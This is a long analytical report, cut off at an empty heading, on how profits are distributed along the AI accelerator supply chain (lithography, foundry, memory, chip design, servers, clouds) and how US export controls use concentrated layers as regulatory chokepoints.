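# How Profit Concentration Along the AI Hardware Supply Chain Shapes Regulatory Chokepoints

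## The AI hardware chain and the controls on it

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised computers, whose capacity is called compute. Most compute comes from accelerators, chips for AI calculations, of which Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best known. No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. Firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States each supply a machine, a part or a step. Other firms build the chips into servers, and cloud companies rent the servers out. Since 2022 the US government has used this chain to control who gets advanced compute, chiefly to keep it from China. The rules apply to companies whose profits range from a few cents to more than half of each dollar of sales.

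### From lithography machine to cloud customer

Production of an Nvidia accelerator starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells EUV machines. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* notes that the two other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon of Japan, have no working EUV product. ASML bought the makers of its light sources and owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A chip factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan as makers of these machines.

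The machines go to foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's AI accelerators, and its leadership put its share at 99% in 2024. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States can also make advanced chips. Samsung has pursued orders for custom AI chips, while Intel lost ground for years and has only recently started large-scale production of its most advanced chips.

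A processor needs a constant supply of data, so the accelerator also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. Specialist companies such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China do packaging, but the leading foundries now do more of this work themselves.

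Nvidia owns none of these factories. It designs the chip with software from suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys, pays the foundry to make it and sells the result. It also writes CUDA, the software layer through which most AI programs use its chips. The OECD counts CUDA among the reasons AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, has struggled to catch up. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, mostly for their own data centres. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu design them in China.

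Server makers come next in the chain, including Dell and Supermicro in the United States and Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan. They fit accelerators into complete machines with power, cooling and networking, and sell the machines directly or through resellers. The buyers include hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds (newer, smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators). The end customer, perhaps a company training a model, may rent chips without ever owning one.

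The word "chain" simplifies what is really a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations. It counts one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The direction is not always clear. ASML is about as far upstream as a firm can be, yet it owns a stake in the French model developer Mistral. The search started from 36 model providers, so the map is densest around those companies and sparser near the toolmakers.

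### Margins, market power and chokepoints

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of producing what the firm sold. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research and running costs, but not interest and tax. The two can differ widely. Suppose a chip designer sells 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, for $3 billion. It pays the foundry, memory maker and packager $9,000 per chip, or $900 million, which leaves $2.1 billion, a gross margin of 70%. If it spends another $1.8 billion on engineers, software and administration, it has $300 million left, an operating margin of 10%.

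If the firm sold 200,000 chips with the same research budget, its gross margin would still be 70%, but its operating profit would rise to $2.4 billion, or 40% of sales. A firm with large research costs therefore depends heavily on sales volume, which export controls reduce. A server maker that pays $270,000 for parts and assembly and sells the machine for $300,000 has a gross margin of 10%, and its operating margin must be lower still. Neither measure counts interest, so both can make a neocloud that has borrowed heavily to buy chips look more profitable than it is.

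Market power is the ability to hold prices above cost without losing customers to a rival. A high gross margin suggests market power but does not prove it, since the margin may only recover past research spending. A chokepoint is a step in the chain with few suppliers and no ready substitute, so that refusing supply stops whatever depends on it. EUV lithography is one example. Every accelerator in a data centre needs a server, but server assembly is not a chokepoint because a customer refused by one server maker can try several others.

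### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and fines offenders. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. BIS does not always write the rules itself. In its press release on the newest rule, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

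BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, in which high-performance chips have the code 3A090 and the computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Before shipping, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any of these facts can mean the exporter needs a licence. BIS and other agencies judge licence applications by a published standard, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which means the agencies weigh the facts. The standard also affects whether firms apply. When BIS moved one class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

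*U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service study, describes the Entity List as a register of foreign people and organisations whose activities threaten, or could threaten, US security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods and some other items. A weakness of the list is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally applied it only to the entities it names. After BIS listed Huawei, the company sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

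Neither tool would achieve much if it covered only goods made in the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS stresses in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that there are several such rules, each aimed at a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses. In 2020, BIS extended this jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei.

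A case against the German engineering group Bosch shows how far the 2020 rule reaches. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), two German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components derived from US technology or software. Because Bosch also knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, it needed American licences for these German products. BIS fined it about $36 million in June 2026.

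BIS can also require a licence for a particular sale without publishing a rule, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in 2022, according to the news report *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*.

The controls have two limits that affect how firms behave. The first is that much of the liability depends on "knowledge". BIS publishes red flags, warning signs that should make a seller look harder at a customer, and it added eight in December 2024. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the knowledge standard limits a firm's responsibility for the final use of its goods. A seller who asks few questions may therefore be hard to punish. The second limit is diplomatic. Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own, but allies can object.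 In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government opposed the reach of a proposed US law on toolmakers, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

Compute controls are government rules on who may buy, own or rent AI computing power. They take several forms, and one rule often combines a few.

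| Form | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sale | The supplier does not ship. | BIS presumes denial when an exporter wants to send China a chip more powerful than the January 2026 ceiling. |
| Licensing | The supplier asks permission first, and BIS can attach conditions. | Exporters have needed licences to send top accelerators to China since October 2022. |
| Volume limits | The government caps how much a buyer or country receives. | For chips under the January 2026 ceiling, China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a model as US customers. |
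| Reporting | The supplier tells the government what it shipped and to whom. | Exporters must report accelerators that they send without a licence to US companies' sites in five countries with a high risk of diversion, the movement of goods to a buyer or place that the rules exclude. |
| Location checks | An inspector, or a signal from the hardware, confirms that the goods are where the buyer promised. | BIS inspects licensed buyers, but has had difficulty doing so in China. |
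| Customer checks | The seller or cloud company finds out who the buyer is, who owns it and who will use the machines. | Chinese buyers of licensed chips must screen the people who use them remotely. |

### The main rules, October 2022 to December 2026

- **7 October 2022:** In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau imposed controls on advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, with China as the main target.
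- **25 October 2023:** In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, the bureau changed the technical thresholds that Nvidia had designed its China chips to avoid, and extended the licence requirement to more countries.
- **25 October 2023:** In BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the bureau brought more chipmaking tools under control.
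- **2 December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory and further tools, with new foreign direct product rules to reach equipment from other countries.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, which it never enforced and said in May 2025 that it would withdraw.
- **16 January 2025:** In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau gave foundries and packagers new duties to check whose chips they were making.
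- **April 2025:** The government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker accelerator for the Chinese market, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS extended the Entity List to companies that listed parties own by half or more, then suspended this "Affiliates Rule" that November, and in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
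- **15 January 2026:** In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States.
- **April 2026:** The Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to halt sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, as the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported.
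- **19 November 2026:** In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The foundry rule of January 2025 turns manufacturers into a checkpoint by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. In April, BIS (2026) restated the three ways to overcome that presumption, which involve a chip designer that BIS has approved, a packager that BIS has approved, or a designer that meets set criteria. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries. It left the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips with worldwide scope, according to the law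 firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US export controls have not moved steadily in one direction. BIS lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the government. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) examines the legal basis for that deal. Companies can see from this record that the rules are negotiable, which gives them a reason to spend money on lobbying as well as compliance.

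By the end of 2026 the controls apply to every step from the toolmaker to the cloud company, but the burden differs. A toolmaker mostly has to give up sales. A server maker or cloud company has to know its customers, which takes staff time that a 10% gross margin may not easily cover. A common guess is therefore that firms with thin margins will resist or neglect the rules, while rich firms can afford to obey. The opposite guess is also reasonable, since a firm that earns 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales loses far more when a rule closes a market. Does a firm's share of the profits predict whether it helps or hinders these rules?

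## Where the profit sits and why

As of late 2026, the memory maker SK hynix has the widest operating margin in the AI hardware chain. It kept 80% of its latest quarter's sales as operating profit, while Nvidia kept 67% and TSMC 59%. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines but kept about 35% over 2025, the least of the four.

### Margins layer by layer

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8%, and its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of sales. The two margins are close because research, salaries and other running costs were only $9.2 billion, or 8% of sales. The difference was much larger at ASML, which had a gross margin of 53% and an operating margin of about 35% in 2025.

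TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% and an operating margin of 60.3% for the second quarter and forecast slightly lower margins for the third, when they fell to 66.4% and 58.7%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall in gross margin to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips, TSMC's newest product. A new process is expensive in its first months because the factory already costs money to run but produces few usable chips. A foundry's margin can therefore fall even when demand is at a record high.

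The companies' fiscal years end on different dates, and the figures in several rows are a year or two older than those for TSMC and Nvidia.

| Layer | Company | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | third quarter 2026 | 57.5% | about 35% (2025) |
| Foundry and packaging | TSMC | third quarter 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Foundry | Intel's foundry unit | 2025 | – | about −58% |
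| Memory | SK hynix | latest quarter, 2026 | above 80% | 80% |
| Memory | Samsung's chip division | fourth quarter 2025 | – | about 37% |
| Memory | Micron | September–November 2025 | 56% | 45% |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| Accelerators | AMD | 2025 | 50% | 11% |
| Custom accelerators | Broadcom | year to November 2025 | 68% | 40% |
| Servers | Dell | year to January 2025 | 22% | 7% |
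| Servers | Supermicro | year to June 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| Servers | Foxconn | 2024 | 6% | 3% |
| Distribution | TD Synnex | year to November 2024 | 7% | 2% |
| Neocloud | CoreWeave | third quarter 2025 | – | 4% |
| Hyperscaler | Amazon Web Services | 2025 | – | 35% |
| Hyperscaler | Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud | year to June 2025 | – | 42% |
| Hyperscaler | Google Cloud | 2025 | – | 24% |

Memory prices have risen steeply since late 2025, so Samsung and Micron almost certainly earn more now than their rows in the table show. The gap between the chip companies and the server makers is too wide for a year's delay in the data to matter.

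Almost none of these companies sells only AI hardware, so a company-wide margin is a poor guide to what a firm earns on any one AI product and may be too high or too low. ASML's 57.5% mixes EUV machines with repair work and older lithography machines, where Nikon and Canon compete. TSMC makes phone and laptop chips in the same factories as AI chips. Samsung's chip division combines memory with a contract foundry that has been losing money. Broadcom, which helps Google build its accelerators, also owns a large business-software operation with very high margins, so its 68% margin is weak evidence of what it earns on a Google chip. Dell also sells office computers. A company-wide margin is still a fair guide to how much money a firm has for compliance staff or lobbyists.

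Intel and AMD show that operating in a concentrated layer does not guarantee profit. Intel runs advanced factories in the same layer as TSMC and lost about $10 billion on them in 2025, because the costs of a modern chip factory hardly change when orders fall short. AMD has a respectable gross margin, but it spends close to a quarter of its sales on research, while Nvidia spreads its research costs over far more chips.

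### How concentrated each layer is

The economist Piyush Akimitsu has put the layers on a common scale. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities apply when they review mergers. One takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with a quarter of the market each score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

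| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Same as this many equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The packaging figure is 90 squared because it counts only TSMC and leaves out the remaining tenth of the market. Akimitsu deliberately omits small firms that a data source lumps together, so that the published index is a minimum. The omission hardly matters here, because a single rival holding the whole missing tenth would add only 10², or 100 points.

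For memory, the smaller firms do affect the total. The leader's 57% share squared gives 3,249, well short of Akimitsu's published figure of 4,174. Two firms hold the other 43%, and if their shares are 22% and 21%, the sum is exactly 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators but estimates that one firm supplies about 86% of them. The same arithmetic puts the accelerator index between 7,396 and 7,592, depending on how the rest of the market divides. The 86% share also depends on how one counts the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use. Foundries score about as high as packagers. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, assumes in its estimates that TSMC has around 90% of the most advanced capacity, which again gives about 8,100.

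The layers rank in opposite order in the two tables. From lithography to foundries, accelerators and memory, the concentration index falls from 10,000 to about 8,100, then 7,400, then 4,174, while gross margins rise from 57.5% to 66.4%, 74.8% and above 80%. Four companies in the middle of a boom are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern would have looked different three years earlier. But they are enough to show that the most concentrated layer doesn't always collect the most profit.

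Economists have long warned against inferring market power from concentration alone. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argued in 2019 that concentration is an unreliable measure by itself, partly because a firm can win a large share by being more efficient, and partly because a market drawn too broadly doesn't show who competes with whom. Akimitsu replies that each AI layer is a single production step that no buyer can skip, so the boundary is right. This answers the boundary objection fairly well for EUV and packaging, but less well for cloud computing, where Akimitsu had to use revenue in place of installed computing capacity and where a hyperscaler and a small GPU-rental firm sell rather different things.

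The index also leaves out two things that matter more here, spare capacity and the concentration of buyers. Three memory makers will undercut one another if they have idle factories but not if they are sold out, yet the score is the same in both cases. On the buying side, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone took 69.3% of the world's HBM in 2025. Squaring that share gives buyers a score of at least 4,800, higher than the sellers' score. Nvidia plainly could not dictate the price of memory in 2026, although concentration alone might suggest that it could.

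### What one accelerator costs

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the gross margin on the B200, one of Nvidia's main data-centre chips of 2025, at about 80%. That implies a selling price near $32,000.

Most of the $6,400 can be calculated from Epoch AI's published assumptions. The B200 contains two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each. TSMC cuts them from 300-millimetre silicon wafers, which Epoch assumes cost $17,000 each. A wafer has room for a little over 60 dies. Epoch's central guess is that 60% of them work, with a range of 40% to 70%, so one wafer yields enough good dies for about 19 chips. That makes roughly $900 of silicon per accelerator. The 192 gigabytes of memory, at about $15 per gigabyte, add $2,880.

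| Part of a B200 | Approximate cost | Share of a $32,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 9% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 3% |
| Everything else | $1,500 | 5% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $25,600 | 80% |

"Everything else" is the remainder after the other three. Epoch's method also allows for circuit boards, power parts, and the working dies and memory that are scrapped when packaging fails. Nvidia publishes none of these costs, and Epoch works with ranges, so the table is accurate to within several hundred dollars at best.

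TSMC sells both the dies and the packaging, for about $2,000 in all. If it earns its usual gross margin of two-thirds, it keeps about $1,300 of gross profit on each accelerator, while Nvidia keeps $25,600. Nvidia makes nearly twenty times as much even though the two companies' gross margins are less than ten points apart, because TSMC's margin applies to a much smaller share of the final price. ASML's share is smaller still, and it comes from selling machines to TSMC, with no payment for each chip they print.

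Component spending has since shifted towards memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks component spending by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase, and memory's share of the total grew from about half to about two-thirds. This is partly because newer chips carry more memory. The B300, successor to the B200, has 288 gigabytes.

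### Why the sole supplier does not earn the most

Simple economic theory predicts that ASML should be the richest firm in the chain. The relevant idea is double marginalisation, which Joseph Spengler described in 1950 and Akimitsu uses as a first reason to care about concentration at every layer. When one monopolist sells to another, each adds its own mark-up, so the final price is higher and output lower than if a single company owned both.

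Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. One company doing everything would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600. If the work is split between a supplier, which makes the part, and a designer, which resells it, the supplier's best price is $60 and the designer's is then $80. Customers buy only 20 units, the supplier earns $800 and the designer earns $400. With a third monopolist at the end of the chain, the prices are $60, $80 and $90, and the profits are $400, $200 and $100. Each firm earns half as much as the one before it.

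In the real chain ASML stands near the start and does worst of the four. Several of the model's assumptions fail for it.

ASML has less pricing power than the supplier in the model, which makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. It would have almost no EUV business without TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel, which are wealthy and patient customers. Some have also been investors. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought stakes in ASML totaling 23% and helped fund its EUV research. ASML also depends on Carl Zeiss in Germany as its only supplier of optics, so part of what a chipmaker pays for a machine goes to Zeiss. The contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors lowers ASML's margin. But its operating margin was about 33% in 2023 and 35% in 2025, and that stability during an exceptional boom suggests that these factors limit what ASML can charge.

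Shortage does the opposite for memory. In the two-firm example, suppose the supplier's factory can make only 10 units. Customers bid the final price up to $90. The designer would pay almost that much for each part rather than go without, so the supplier's margin can climb from 67% towards 78% while the designer's shrinks. Because the factory's capacity already limits output, the mark-ups affect only who keeps the money, which is usually whoever owns the scarce step.

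The scarce step has shifted quickly from advanced packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI's component data, four chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98% of TSMC's advanced packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. TSMC then roughly doubled its capacity, and their share fell to between 83% and 86%. Meanwhile, their share of the world's HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, and by May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

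Advanced processor wafers were never as scarce as packaging. The four designers used only about a tenth of the wafers in 2025, compared with 87% of the packaging (another Epoch AI estimate gives 12% and above 90%). Apple alone probably buys more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. An AI company that wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker, and TSMC has to set its prices in a market where phone makers are still important customers. That may be why TSMC, despite its near-monopoly, charges around $900 for the silicon in a $32,000 product. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, so Epoch expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck, which would strengthen TSMC's bargaining position.

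How fast a shortage turns into profit depends on contract terms. Prices for much ordinary memory change at least every quarter, so SK hynix could charge more almost as soon as supply ran short. Chipmakers order lithography machines long in advance, and ASML's prices respond slowly. As a bargaining move, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, according to Epoch. ASML would then get orders for machines that SK hynix didn't have to pay for.

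Nvidia's customers have more bargaining power than the memory makers' customers do. Hyperscalers bought $49 billion of the $89 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to July 2026, and the biggest of them can design their own chips. Epoch estimates that Amazon's output of its Trainium2 accelerator rose from 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the last, and that Google would make about 440,000 of its chips in the first quarter of 2026. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested, are designing chips too. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, replied that many custom chips only run finished models for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's work everywhere and for every task. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but about half of Nvidia's data-centre business does come from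 smaller clouds, governments and ordinary companies that don't want to design a chip, and its gross margin rose by 1.4 points over the year to October. So far custom chips seem to limit how much further Nvidia can raise its prices rather than push them down. They don't restrain the memory makers, since Google's and Amazon's accelerators need HBM as well.

### Nvidia's margin and the price of memory

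Nvidia blamed memory prices, not competition, when it warned that its margin would fall. On the August call Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, told investors to expect a gross margin of about 74% in the third quarter and a low of 71% to 72% in the fourth. She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further into the next year. She forecast a recovery to between 72% and 73% in fiscal 2028, once price increases that Nvidia had already arranged took effect in that year's first quarter. The third-quarter margin was 74.8%, above the forecast.

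Akimitsu's general rule is that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. Memory is about 45% of the cost of Nvidia's B200. If HBM doubled in price, the chip would cost $9,300 to make, and Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 80% to 71% if it kept the price at $32,000.

If Nvidia then passed the whole $2,900 on to its customers, it would charge $34,900 and earn the same $25,600 as before, but its margin would recover only to 73%. To restore the full 80%, it would need to charge $46,500. Nvidia's margin can therefore fall while its profit in dollars stays the same, and its forecast of a partial recovery is consistent with passing on its added costs and little more. The match is loose, since the B200 is an older chip and Nvidia's company-wide margin also covers networking equipment and whole racks.

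Akimitsu uses the same rule to argue that losing a scarce input threatens the AI industry more than paying extra for it. The argument applies best to materials such as gallium, which are a tiny part of a chip's cost. Memory is now so expensive that its price also harms the industry.

### Memory's losses in 2023

Three years earlier, memory makers were losing money. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 on sales of 32.8 trillion, a margin of −24%. Micron's margin was −37% in its 2023 financial year. Buyers of phones, computers and servers had stocked up during the pandemic and then stopped ordering, and memory makers sold chips for less than they cost to make.

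| Company | Operating margin, 2023 | Latest operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | −24% | 80% (2026) |
| Nvidia | 54% (year to January 2024) | 67% (2026) |
| TSMC | 43% | 59% (2026) |
| ASML | 33% | about 35% (2025) |

The same three companies made nearly all the world's HBM in both years, but the price rose. A memory factory costs about as much to run in a bad year as in a good one, so nearly every extra dollar of price becomes profit. A company with costs of $100 a unit loses $20 a unit at a price of $80, or 25% of sales, and makes $400 a unit at a price of $500, or 80% of sales. If SK hynix's unit costs had stayed the same, raising its margin from −24% to 80% would have taken prices about six times as high. But its products also changed, as HBM grew from a sideline into a large part of the business.

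HBM also made ordinary memory scarcer. Micron has said that making HBM takes about three times as much wafer as making the same amount of standard memory, so every wafer that moves to AI leaves fewer for laptops and phones. SK hynix's 80% therefore includes profit on products that aren't used with AI accelerators.

ASML's margins are the steadiest in the table. Ranked by margin, SK hynix would have come last in 2023 and first in 2026, though its position in the supply chain barely changed. A ranking of suppliers by profit therefore largely reflects where each one is in the price cycle.

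### Thin margins at the end of the chain

Server makers take in a great deal of money but, unlike ASML, keep very little of it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the parts for one of Nvidia's newest racks, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, cost about $7.8 million. The GPUs account for almost $4 million of that, or $55,000 each, and memory for about $2 million. These two figures may overlap because the HBM is inside the GPUs.

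Supermicro's gross margin was 11% in the year to June 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the last quarter of 2025, as a few very large customers took more of its output. At 6.3%, a maker that spent $7.8 million on parts for a rack would sell it for about $8.3 million, leaving some $520,000 to cover engineers, warranties and the cost of borrowing until the customer pays. If one customer failed to pay for a rack, the loss would equal the gross profit on about fifteen others.

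Server makers' margins are thin for structural reasons, and rising memory prices make them thinner. Server makers cannot design around Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia increasingly designs the whole rack, including the networking, so assemblers have less to offer that rivals can't match. A maker that adds a fixed $500,000 for its work earns 10% on a $5 million rack, but only about 6% if more expensive parts raise the price to $8.3 million. Dell's 22% margin comes largely from its other businesses, and its operating margin is only 7%.

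Distributors and resellers buy finished equipment and resell it, often providing credit and installation. TD Synnex, one of the largest, earned about two cents of operating profit per dollar of sales in 2024. Small private resellers don't publish accounts, so their margins are mostly a guess. Their ordinary business is unlikely to be more profitable than that of large distributors, which buy on better terms, but a scarce GPU can sell for much more in a country where official sellers aren't allowed to ship it.

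Neoclouds are less profitable than their gross margins suggest. CoreWeave's direct costs of running its service take only about a quarter of its revenue, but that figure excludes most of the depreciation on its chips. After depreciation, its operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 was $52 million on revenue of about $1.4 billion, or 4%. Interest on its debt was $311 million in the same quarter, six times the operating profit. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If it spread the cost over three, the yearly charge would double and wipe out the operating profit.

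Nvidia has found ways to share in whatever the neoclouds earn. On the August call, Kress described deals in which Nvidia reassures lenders by promising to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, and takes a cut of the rental income above an agreed floor. She pointed out that Nvidia is paid for the hardware and again from the rent. Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion can go to Nvidia for the Rubin generation. At a gross margin of around 75%, up to about half of the customer's building cost would become Nvidia's gross profit.

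The hyperscalers rent out the same chips and keep between 24% and 42% of their cloud sales as profit. They borrow cheaply, fill their machines with thousands of other customers' work, and sell databases and software on top. Akimitsu's cloud index of 1,410 mainly reflects these large companies. It doesn't show that a neocloud in the same layer, with a few big customers and expensive debt, may have almost nothing left after paying its lenders.

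## What makes a supplier useful to a regulator

Profit shows who gets paid for an accelerator, but a regulator needs to know whose refusal to sell would keep a buyer from getting one, and who would notice if the buyer got one anyway. A layer of the supply chain is most useful to a regulator when it has few suppliers, its customers have no substitute within the time that matters, its goods come in units that an inspector can count, its sellers can find out who the buyers are, and a government has legal power over those sellers.

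### Why compute is easier to govern than data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware, based on four properties. First, large systems are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips need 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Second, whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. Third, an inspector can count chips and measure how fast they calculate. Fourth, a few firms dominate several steps of production.

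Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and skilled people medium or low on every one. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, for example, and the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s.

These ratings are judgements about compute as a whole, and individual layers differ a good deal. You can't tell from a wafer count whether TSMC made phone chips or accelerators, while a finished accelerator has a known model and specification. A seller can also keep people off a chip only if it knows whom to exclude, so the buyer's identity deserves its own place on the list.

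Concentration makes the other conditions easier to meet. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that when new chips come from few sources, they are easier to track and inspectors have fewer plants to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes following every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation. That plan depends on TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging. It also assumes that nobody can secretly make frontier chips, which is reasonable today because the plants are so large and complex. The assumption becomes less reasonable if the rules start to cover simpler chips.

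### Legal power over the hub

A supplier at the centre of a network is useful only to a government with authority over that supplier. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) bases this argument on the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks built SWIFT to save money, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it. Governments with power over SWIFT could cut off an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and could also read the payment instructions, which they call the panopticon effect.

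To collect information through a hub or cut others off from it, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that jurisdiction. The United States had both in finance, as long as Europe agreed. On the internet, it could make American companies hand over information but had no legal means of ordering them to cut other countries off.

When key suppliers are based in several countries, those countries' governments may have to act together. This applies to AI hardware, since ASML, TSMC, SK hynix and Nvidia are each based in a different country. The foreign direct product rule lets the US act alone to some extent, but Washington still negotiates over Dutch and Korean licences.

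SWIFT also has an advantage over most chip suppliers because it handles every payment message its members send, while a foundry handles each chip only once before it leaves. Among the hardware layers, only cloud companies deal with their customers' use of the chips every day.

### What a threat is worth

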